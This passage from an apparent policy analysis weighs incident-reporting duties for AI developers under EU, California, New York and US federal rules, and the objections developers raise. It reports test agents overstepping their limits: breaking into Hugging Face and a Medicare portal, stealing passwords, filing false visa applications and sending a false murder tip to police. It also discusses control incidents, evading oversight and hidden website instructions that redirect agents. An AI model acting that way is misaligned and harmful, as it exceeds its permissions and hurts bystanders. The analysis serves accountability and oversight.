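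It's also uncertain whether European law requires developers to report cybersecurity breaches. The Act doesn't include them in its list of harms, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the code's. Fischer and Presta therefore think the Act arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch also warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The simplest remedy would be to add serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list, so that the duty to report them didn't depend on guidance or on which companies had signed the code.

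Even on the broadest reading, these rules would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone except the authorities. Its public statement on 21 July was voluntary. If OpenAI had only filed a report in Brussels, other developers would have depended on an official to warn them.

### What the US government demands

The United States has no federal law specifically for incidents involving advanced AI, but Merken and Scarcella describe several general laws that can apply. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states also require companies to notify people when certain kinds of their personal data leak.

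These laws fit AI tests poorly. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if no data leaked and no investor or consumer was harmed. When an agent steals personal data from another company, that company may have to notify its customers even if the tester says nothing.

On 9 October 2026 the White House tried to go further. Anthropic had just told the government about its models' false visa applications and other incidents. In response, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional", as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. (The government now uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for advanced AI.)

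This is the broadest of the current demands. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and it sets no minimum level of harm. Officials also told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and the affected organisations.

But the statement doesn't define an incident, so read literally it could cover a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. It also doesn't define "immediately" or specify whom companies in general should notify. It mentions a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories but no law that requires them to report. Seven weeks later, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A court would have little to enforce, though a company that wants the government's business or goodwill may comply anyway.

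### The voluntary federal practices

A week after the White House statement, the federal standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and cybersecurity agency (CISA) published much more careful guidance. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. ISSSource's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) adds that the guidance is aimed especially at models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, which are common in hacking tests.

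The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The incident "may or may not affect an external party". A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

The Hugging Face attack was clearly a control incident under these definitions, because OpenAI had told its agents to attack practice targets, not a real company. The agents' use of unauthorised message boards could have qualified earlier, before any outsider was harmed. The false murder tip probably qualifies too. Anthropic had not explicitly banned submitting forms, but the definition includes implicit policies, and the guidance gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

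One exclusion in the guidance could matter to bystanders. If a hostile website hides instructions that trick an agent into attacking someone, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. This exclusion makes sense for studying why agents disobey, but a reporting rule based on this definition should cover both cases, because the owner of the attacked computer needs a warning whether the agent was tricked or disobeyed.

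The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Separating these tasks is useful because a developer can do one and neglect the others. For example, when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner.

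The guidance also asks organisations to give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. This would help a victim that thinks it knows whose agent is in its systems but can't prove it.

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department centre that helped write the guidance were asked to report informally to a White House office. This has raised concerns about the centre's independence. A developer might be less candid when notifying the government if it thought its technical report could become political.

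More federal guidance is likely. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed incident response, evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work. Slides from that workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal reports to a government from the continuing exchange of safety lessons among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. The state and EU rules mostly provide for formal reports.

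### Would reporting near misses be enough?

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, makes seven recommendations for the state and EU rules. The first two are to require reports of near misses and to include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second would settle the dispute over testing in Europe, and it is hard to see a good reason against it, since a password stolen by an AI agent is just as useful to a criminal whether the agent was being tested or was already on sale.

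Requiring companies to report near misses might achieve less than it seems to, because what counts as a near miss depends on what counts as an incident. If California added near misses to SB 53 and changed nothing else, a company could still reasonably conclude that the Hugging Face attack hadn't come close to killing someone or causing a catastrophe. The European code already mentions near misses, but it calls for data on them only when they appear to be connected to a serious incident.

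California would do better to add a trigger based on the agent's conduct, such as entering an outsider's computer system without permission. The federal definition of a control incident shows that such a trigger is possible. According to Merken and Scarcella, a bill in Congress would similarly require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

The drawback is the number of reports. AISI found unauthorised actions on the live internet in about 8% of its test runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 10,000 agents would have about 800 runs to report. The usual rate is probably much lower, but even 1% would mean 100 reports from one exercise. A small state office could easily miss the important ones.

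A sensible rule would require developers to file a full report within days when an agent reaches an outsider's system or contacts a stranger without permission. For incidents that stay inside the laboratory, it would require only regular totals. Developers would need a shared way of scoring severity, or their totals would be as hard to compare as California's disengagement figures were. The federal guidance directs each organisation to set its own scores and defers further work on scoring.

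### Learning from the reports

GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what outsiders can learn, but OpenAI set the scope of that investigation. A legal requirement for independent investigations could remove the developer's control over scope, though it would also have to settle who chooses the investigators and who pays them.

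GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must keep. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of old transcripts only because it had kept them. The European code requires developers to keep information about known incidents, but that doesn't help if they delete a test's logs before anyone realises that something went wrong. Storing every transcript would be expensive, so a rule could begin with tests in which an agent had, or might have had, internet access.

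More reliable ways to tell whose agent did something would help victims in particular, since they can't always find out who ran the test. GovAI also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, regulators would check that they had done so, and the lessons would reach the rest of the industry. GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require developers to share such lessons routinely. Sharing them could help other laboratories without making the full report public. For example, a regulator could warn every developer that an invented company name in a test might match a real web address, without revealing which model was under test or how well it performed. The warning would have little commercial value to a rival.

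In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a more gradual approach. They describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and they say that how to sort incident reports is one of the state's main early decisions.

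Singer and colleagues have a good reason for starting modestly, because AI changes quickly and a detailed rule written too early could lock in the wrong approach. But SB 53 can't produce much evidence about incidents if its threshold excludes nearly all of them. Agents broke into several companies during tests in 2026, yet California's first yearly summary could be almost empty. Lowering the threshold would serve the purpose that Singer and colleagues give for the law. It would also be less likely to lock in a bad policy than a new safety standard would, because it would give the state more information without dictating how developers build their models.

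### Testers outside the current rules

Current laws focus on the developers of the largest models, but contractors such as Irregular and government bodies such as AISI also run dangerous tests. SB 53 requires a developer to report on its own models, so when a contractor's test goes wrong, the duty to report falls on a company that may not know about the incident. The voluntary federal practices are better in this respect because they address organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them.

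Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make a related criticism of New York's law, which identifies risky models by the money and computing power used to train them. They argue that an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works are better guides to the danger. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread from one machine to another.

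Anyone can download such models and run them privately, so the original developer may never learn about an accident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover everyone involved in deploying a model. They also want common standards for reports and cheaper ways to file them. They warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Model size is a poor measure of risk to bystanders. A small model with stolen passwords and an open internet connection can do more damage than a large one in a sealed environment. But a reporting duty on everyone who uses an AI agent would cover millions of people, most of whom would never hear of it, and a regulator couldn't check them. Extending the duty first to organisations that deliberately test agents for dangerous abilities, or give agents under test access to outside systems, would be more practical because these organisations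 are far fewer and already keep logs.

Reporting could take little work for most small testers. A contractor whose agents never reached anyone outside the test would have little to file beyond a yearly total. If its agents broke into a company, the contractor would have to tell that company, the regulator and the model's developer. The regulator could then decide what other testers needed to know and whether to publish the rest.

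## What do developers object to, and how strong are their objections?

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything about their tests. Most of those reasons are much weaker against a rule that covers accidents and near misses and lets a regulator withhold sensitive details. The hardest objection to answer is that developers will stop looking for problems they would have to report.

### Rivals will learn trade secrets

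Elon Musk's AI company xAI raised this objection in its challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI told a federal court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". It argued that companies won't pay to develop new products if they can't protect their methods, and that only rivals would benefit from the details because customers care about how a model performs.

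In March 2026, a judge refused xAI's request to block California's AI training-transparency law. He complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), one of the groups supporting the law on appeal, points out that xAI has already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business.

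Waymo had more success in 2022, with a more specific complaint. An unidentified person had asked California's DMV for Waymo's application to run cars without a driver. The DMV let Waymo black out parts of the file. When the requester objected, the DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued to protect details of its emergency backup system and of how it investigates the causes of collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Sues the California DMV to Keep Driverless Crash Data Secret* (2022). Techwire reported that Waymo also wanted to keep descriptions of crashes secret. The Verge Today quoted Waymo's warning that releasing such secrets could have a "chilling effect" on the whole industry.

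In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge called Waymo's likelihood of winning "very high" and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept the redactions in place. But nobody argued against Waymo, since the DMV did not oppose the order and the requester never appeared. California law also withdraws trade secret protection if secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. The court had no evidence of either, though a cyclist hurt by one of the cars might have supplied some.

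The ruling concerned a permit application, which described how Waymo's cars and staff worked. It did not affect Waymo's separate duty to report collisions and disengagements. It therefore supports secrecy for methods much more than for outcomes, although the two can overlap, since an honest account of why a car hit something may reveal how its software interprets the road.

Limiting disclosure to failures and harm would remove much of the free riding, because rivals can't easily copy a success they haven't heard about. They would still learn which approaches to avoid, but knowing the cause of an accident, such as an open internet connection on a contractor's machines, often has little commercial value.

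The largest developers already share some safety information with each other. In March 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of a trade body called the Frontier Model Forum, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says that the exchange has already led to concrete improvements, and that recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes. A regulator could attach the same condition to the accident reports it passes on, though it would struggle to prove that a company had broken it.

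This private exchange doesn't make a disclosure duty unnecessary. The exchange had existed for 16 months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, yet Anthropic says it began its own search because of OpenAI's public statement. The trade-secret objection is sound for methods and successful results but weak for accidents, as long as a report can leave out the product's engineering details.

### Companies will avoid finding out

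A duty to disclose bad results can discourage a company from testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) concludes that a seller will leave its product untested only if the law requires it to disclose what it finds.

Suppose a product is worth £100 to customers if it is good and nothing if it is bad, with an even chance of each. Customers can't see whether the seller has tested it. They will pay £50 for a product they believe nobody has tested.

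| | Price if the test finds it good | Price if the test finds it bad | Average price with a test | Price without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller may stay silent | £100 | £50 | £75 | £50 |
| Seller must disclose | £100 | £0 | £50 | £50 |

A seller that may hide a bad result gains £25 from testing, before subtracting the cost of the test. If it must disclose the result, it gains nothing, so even a small cost will deter it from testing.

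If customers know that testing is cheap, they will eventually assume that a silent seller has tested its product and found it bad, so they will pay nothing for it. The seller then has to test and publish the results to sell anything. Compulsory disclosure removes this pressure to test, because customers can believe a seller that says it doesn't know whether its product is bad.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, some silent firms don't know their product's quality because finding out would cost them too much. If half the sellers in the example can test cheaply and the other half can't test, a silent seller's product is worth £33 on average. One seller in four knowingly sells a worthless product at that price. But customers can still identify a quarter of all products as good, whereas under compulsory disclosure they can't identify any, because nobody tests. Polinsky and Shavell find that the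 same problem arises under negligence, the common legal standard that makes a firm pay for harm only if it was careless.

The tests here, like those in Herresthal's model, put nobody at risk. The loss from cancelling tests is therefore clearest for closed laboratory work, such as checking whether a model would help someone build a weapon, while cancelling a live test at least spares bystanders a risk.

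Developers can also run a test and then not read the logs. No law required Anthropic to scan 481 million transcripts after it had found its fourth break-in, and a company that had to report everything it found might have searched less thoroughly. The European code's deadlines start only on discovery, so a developer can avoid them by not reading its logs.

The remedy is to require developers to look. A rule could make them keep the logs of any test that might reach outsiders, search those logs within a set time, and investigate complaints. Inspectors could check a sample. A developer that didn't look would then be breaking the rule, so it would gain much less from not knowing. This answers the objection fairly well for live tests, where a regulator can define what to search for. It doesn't work for voluntary safety research in a closed laboratory, because a developer can decide not to study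 a question. Forcing companies to publish every result of that research could do more harm than good.

### Candid reports will end up in court

The details that make an accident report useful to engineers can also help lawyers build a case against the company. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what failed, what the engineers knew at the time, and when the company discovered the problem, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. The Frontier Model Forum says that the value of sharing information "erodes quickly" if companies fear it will expose them to penalties or lawsuits.

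Developers reasonably fear that reporting damage will make them liable for compensation and fines, and this liability can make silence the cheaper choice. Suppose an agent does £10 million of damage to a company, and there is a one in four chance that anyone will trace it to the developer. If the damage is traced or reported, the developer must compensate the company and pay a £20 million fine. Staying silent therefore costs £7.5 million on average, while reporting costs the full £30 million.

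A safe harbour, which legally protects developers that report promptly and candidly, could make reporting less risky for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a version based on existing laws in other fields. Under it, a company that finds a violation through systematic audits, discloses it promptly and corrects it can get a reduced penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

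In the example, waiving the fine isn't enough, because the developer would still pay the victim £10 million if it reported, compared with £7.5 million on average if it kept quiet. The government could also excuse it from paying the victim, but the victim would then bear the loss. A better solution is to raise the fine for concealment above £30 million. Silence would then cost the developer more than £10 million on average, so it would report, and the victim would receive full compensation.

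Aviation is the usual precedent for a safe harbour. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator then usually doesn't penalise them for inadvertent violations, but accidents and crimes aren't covered. European aviation law makes some reports compulsory and others voluntary. It requires identifying details to be removed and, under a principle called "just culture", protects people from punishment for honest mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites the European law as proof that regulators can require people to report and still treat those who do leniently.

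AI differs from aviation in two ways that limit the comparison. Removing names can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few laboratories could have run tens of thousands of agents in a hacking test, so readers would probably guess which one it was. Aviation's protections also apply mainly to the people who report, and an airline still has to compensate passengers after a crash. The closest equivalent for AI would protect the engineer who reports a mistake, and perhaps reduce the company's fine, without limiting victims' claims.

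American aviation law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits but lets the parties use the facts it gathered. An AI law could make a similar compromise by keeping a developer's own analysis of its mistakes out of court while letting victims obtain the logs. Engineers could then speculate about causes without worrying that a lawyer would quote them.

A safe harbour should also depend on telling the victims. If Anthropic had been able to earn protection by reporting its April break-ins only to a regulator, the affected companies might never have learned that they needed to replace stolen passwords or that they had a claim. The objection is a strong argument for punishing developers less when they come forward, but not for letting them leave victims uninformed.

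### Details will help attackers

A full account of how an agent broke into a company could show others how to break into the next one. Security researchers handle this by first telling the people who can repair a flaw, and publishing later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix each one. A regulator could use the same method for AI accidents, with a short public notice at first and the technical details once a repair is available.

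Delaying disclosure doesn't help when nobody can repair the flaw. A test might show that a certain kind of instruction defeats the safeguards of most current models, or that a model can give real help with a biological weapon. Only a small group should see those details, possibly for years. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national hub for AI incidents, where reports would be confidential and only government agencies could see sensitive specifications. But such a hub would attract hackers, because a single break-in would expose every developer's unrepaired flaws.

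*Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, to researchers who want to reproduce an event, and to courts. Its standard reports would replace narrative text with categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. The paper proposes this mainly to protect privacy, but it would also avoid giving attackers instructions.

Publishing only categories would also keep the details of what happened from everyone else. For the Cruise crash, a box marked "pedestrian struck" would have been accurate but badly misleading. Someone independent would therefore need to read the full version and check that the categories are fair.

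The objection that disclosure could help criminals justifies withholding some technical details and delaying others. It rarely justifies hiding that an accident happened, who was affected or how serious it was. For example, disclosing that a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip gives criminals no useful information.

### Disclosure will speed up a race

Developers that learn how close their rivals are may take fewer precautions to stay ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) analyses this with a simple model of competing AI teams. Team i has a capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest xᵢ − sᵢ wins. The winner's AI avoids a disaster with probability sᵢ. Each team would also rather win than see a rival win safely, and the number e measures this hostility. At e = 1, a team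 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e measures the hostility between teams. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to take more risk and overtake it. The leader's safety level is therefore near zero in a close race between hostile teams.

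Suppose two fully hostile teams each have a capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of a disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, it rises to 42%.

Publishing teams' capabilities can make the race less dangerous. If hostility in the model is only 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, publishing them reduces the chance of disaster from 78% to 67%, provided the teams settle on the safety levels that both prefer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, identify two opposing effects: competitors that discover a wide gap between them may relax, while those that discover a narrow gap compete harder and take more risk.

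Both papers are about knowledge of rivals' capabilities, whereas an accident report mainly describes what went wrong. The two can be hard to separate in a hacking test, since a report that agents escaped and broke into a well-defended company also shows how skilled the agents are. A rule could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by exempting test scores, training methods and release plans from disclosure.

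Foreign competition makes the objection stronger, because a developer with strict duties at home could give lessons to foreign rivals and receive none in return. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on rules for reporting serious AI incidents. Of these, 78 record that a rule is missing, and only 27 record a requirement or recommendation to make some kind of report. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions across the study's four areas of AI governance, but only two concern serious incidents.

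Some of those lessons would still be worth sharing. An agent that escapes from a foreign laboratory can attack a British hospital as easily as a hospital in its own country, so everyone benefits if that laboratory learns to contain its agents. Governments can also apply their rules to every developer that sells in their market, as the EU does, although those rules won't cover a laboratory that sells nothing there. The race objection is a serious reason to keep reports about capabilities confidential, but a much weaker reason not to publish the causes of accidents.

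### Small firms and conflicting state rules

One worry is that reporting would burden start-ups more than large companies, because a start-up may have to take an engineer off the product to write reports, while a large company can hire staff to do it. Evidence from Europe suggests that this worry is realistic, since requiring companies to publish their accounts concentrated innovation in fewer and larger firms. California's SB 53 avoids most of this problem by covering only developers of very large models, but that also exempts small testers whose agents could do just as much damage.

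If the duty to disclose depended on what the agents did rather than on the developer's size, it would cover those testers. It would add relatively little work for careful firms, because a firm whose agents broke into a stranger's computer would have to investigate anyway.

A good form would reduce the work further. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) proposes that the first report ask only for what a developer can reasonably provide, such as the system, how it was being used, the kind and rough size of the harm, and the suspected causes. The developer would mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and could supply the technical analysis later. This would also address the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that deadlines are often set as if a company had already found the root cause, which makes reports unreliable.

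The forum also warns against broad or vague definitions, because regulators would receive too many reports to find the important ones, and companies would interpret the rule in different ways. Companies did interpret California's rules for reporting disengagements in different ways. R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted* recalls that critics of the state's rules called them "garbage in, garbage out". The forum proposes leaving near misses to voluntary sharing, which would limit the number of reports but also let each company decide which warnings others received.

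Developers have a stronger objection to differences between state rules, because complying with several sets of definitions and deadlines costs money without making anyone safer. Bommasani and colleagues consider harmonisation critical to reducing the burden on developers, and say states can work towards it while trying new policies.

Congress could replace the state rules with a national one. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft from one Republican and one Democrat that would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. This would be simpler for developers, but few of the accidents of 2026 were close to catastrophic, so states could lose the power to require reports of such accidents without Congress requiring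 them instead.

Governments could solve most of the problem without such a trade by agreeing on one form and accepting copies of reports filed with each other, as California's DMV now does with federal crash reports. Developers are right to complain about conflicting rules, but the conflict is a reason to standardise the reports rather than abolish them. A federal form may be coming. Hoefer reports that the White House task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for laboratories to report breaches and other incidents.

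### Compelled reports and free speech

American companies can also argue that a disclosure law forces them to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that whether this argument succeeds depends largely on which of three legal tests a court applies.

| Test | What it applies to | What the state must show | Usual result |
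|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone must say | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, directly advanced by a law no broader than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden | The law survives |

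Courts have recently reached different results on disclosure laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It applied strict scrutiny because these topics were so contested. But in 2026 a federal judge threw out a similar challenge by X Corp., another Musk company, to New York's law on disclosing content-moderation policies, according to Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law*.

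The main AI case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data disclosure law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the March ruling. Judge Jesus Bernal treated the required summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He concluded that xAI had not shown it was likely to win but did have "a distinct possibility of prevailing".

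The company, now called SpaceXAI, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. A broad ruling in its favour could threaten the transparency rules in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A spokesperson for a group on California's side called the chance of that "probably pretty low". Some defenders of free speech also support the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

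A public duty to report test accidents could be harder to defend than AB 2013 in one respect. Judge Bernal's reasoning depended on the link to customers, but a report about an unreleased model mainly helps bystanders, who aren't buying anything. A court might decide that such a report isn't commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. But warning people that someone has stolen their passwords is a stronger reason for a law than helping shoppers compare products.

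The wording of the law will matter too. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts instead of judgements and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Under that advice, lawmakers could safely require a developer to report when an agent entered someone else's system, what it took and when the developer noticed. Making the developer publish an opinion on whether the event showed an increased risk of catastrophe would be riskier, and one part of SB 53 requires a judgement close to that.

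Lawmakers can also avoid much of the free-speech problem by having developers report to a regulator, which then publishes its own summary. The developer still has to provide information, but it doesn't have to address the public in words the state has chosen. In the United States, the objection is therefore much stronger against some ways of publishing test outcomes than against reporting itself, and it has no legal force elsewhere.

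### The opposite complaint, that disclosure is too weak

Some critics think that disclosure rules require too little of developers. *Deviant Machines* (2026) studies AI agents that broke their rules and concludes that nearly all of its cases appear to fall outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. It argues that a regulator needs a count of both the cases developers contained and those they didn't to learn which behaviour is dangerous.

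Better reports would still achieve little if nobody acted on them. The Future Society (2026), a policy organisation, summarised an international meeting on preventing serious AI incidents by saying that the capacity to respond "exists on paper only" and that enforcement is "largely absent". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly warns that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them. For example, an official who learned at night that an AI agent was out of control in a hospital's network would need technical staff, a contact at the developer and the authority to order a shutdown.

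Companies can turn scrutiny to their advantage. Raji and colleagues warn that a company may ignore an audit's results or use them to disguise deeper failures. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised 100% accuracy under a method it attributed to a civil liberties group, while facing legal action over how it collected and used people's data. An AI developer could similarly win praise for openness by publishing a long list of harmless near misses, without fixing the monitoring that let them happen.

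Developers object that disclosure would do little to reduce harm, and they are largely right about the current rules. Disclosure reduced harm in other industries where someone could put pressure on the company. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did, and no AI regulator in California has a comparable power over laboratories.

But the complaint doesn't show that disclosure is useless. California's attorney general already had the power to sue OpenAI but still spent months trying to find out what had happened. A regulator with strong powers but no information would have the same difficulty, and could only close down tests at random or wait for a victim to notice.
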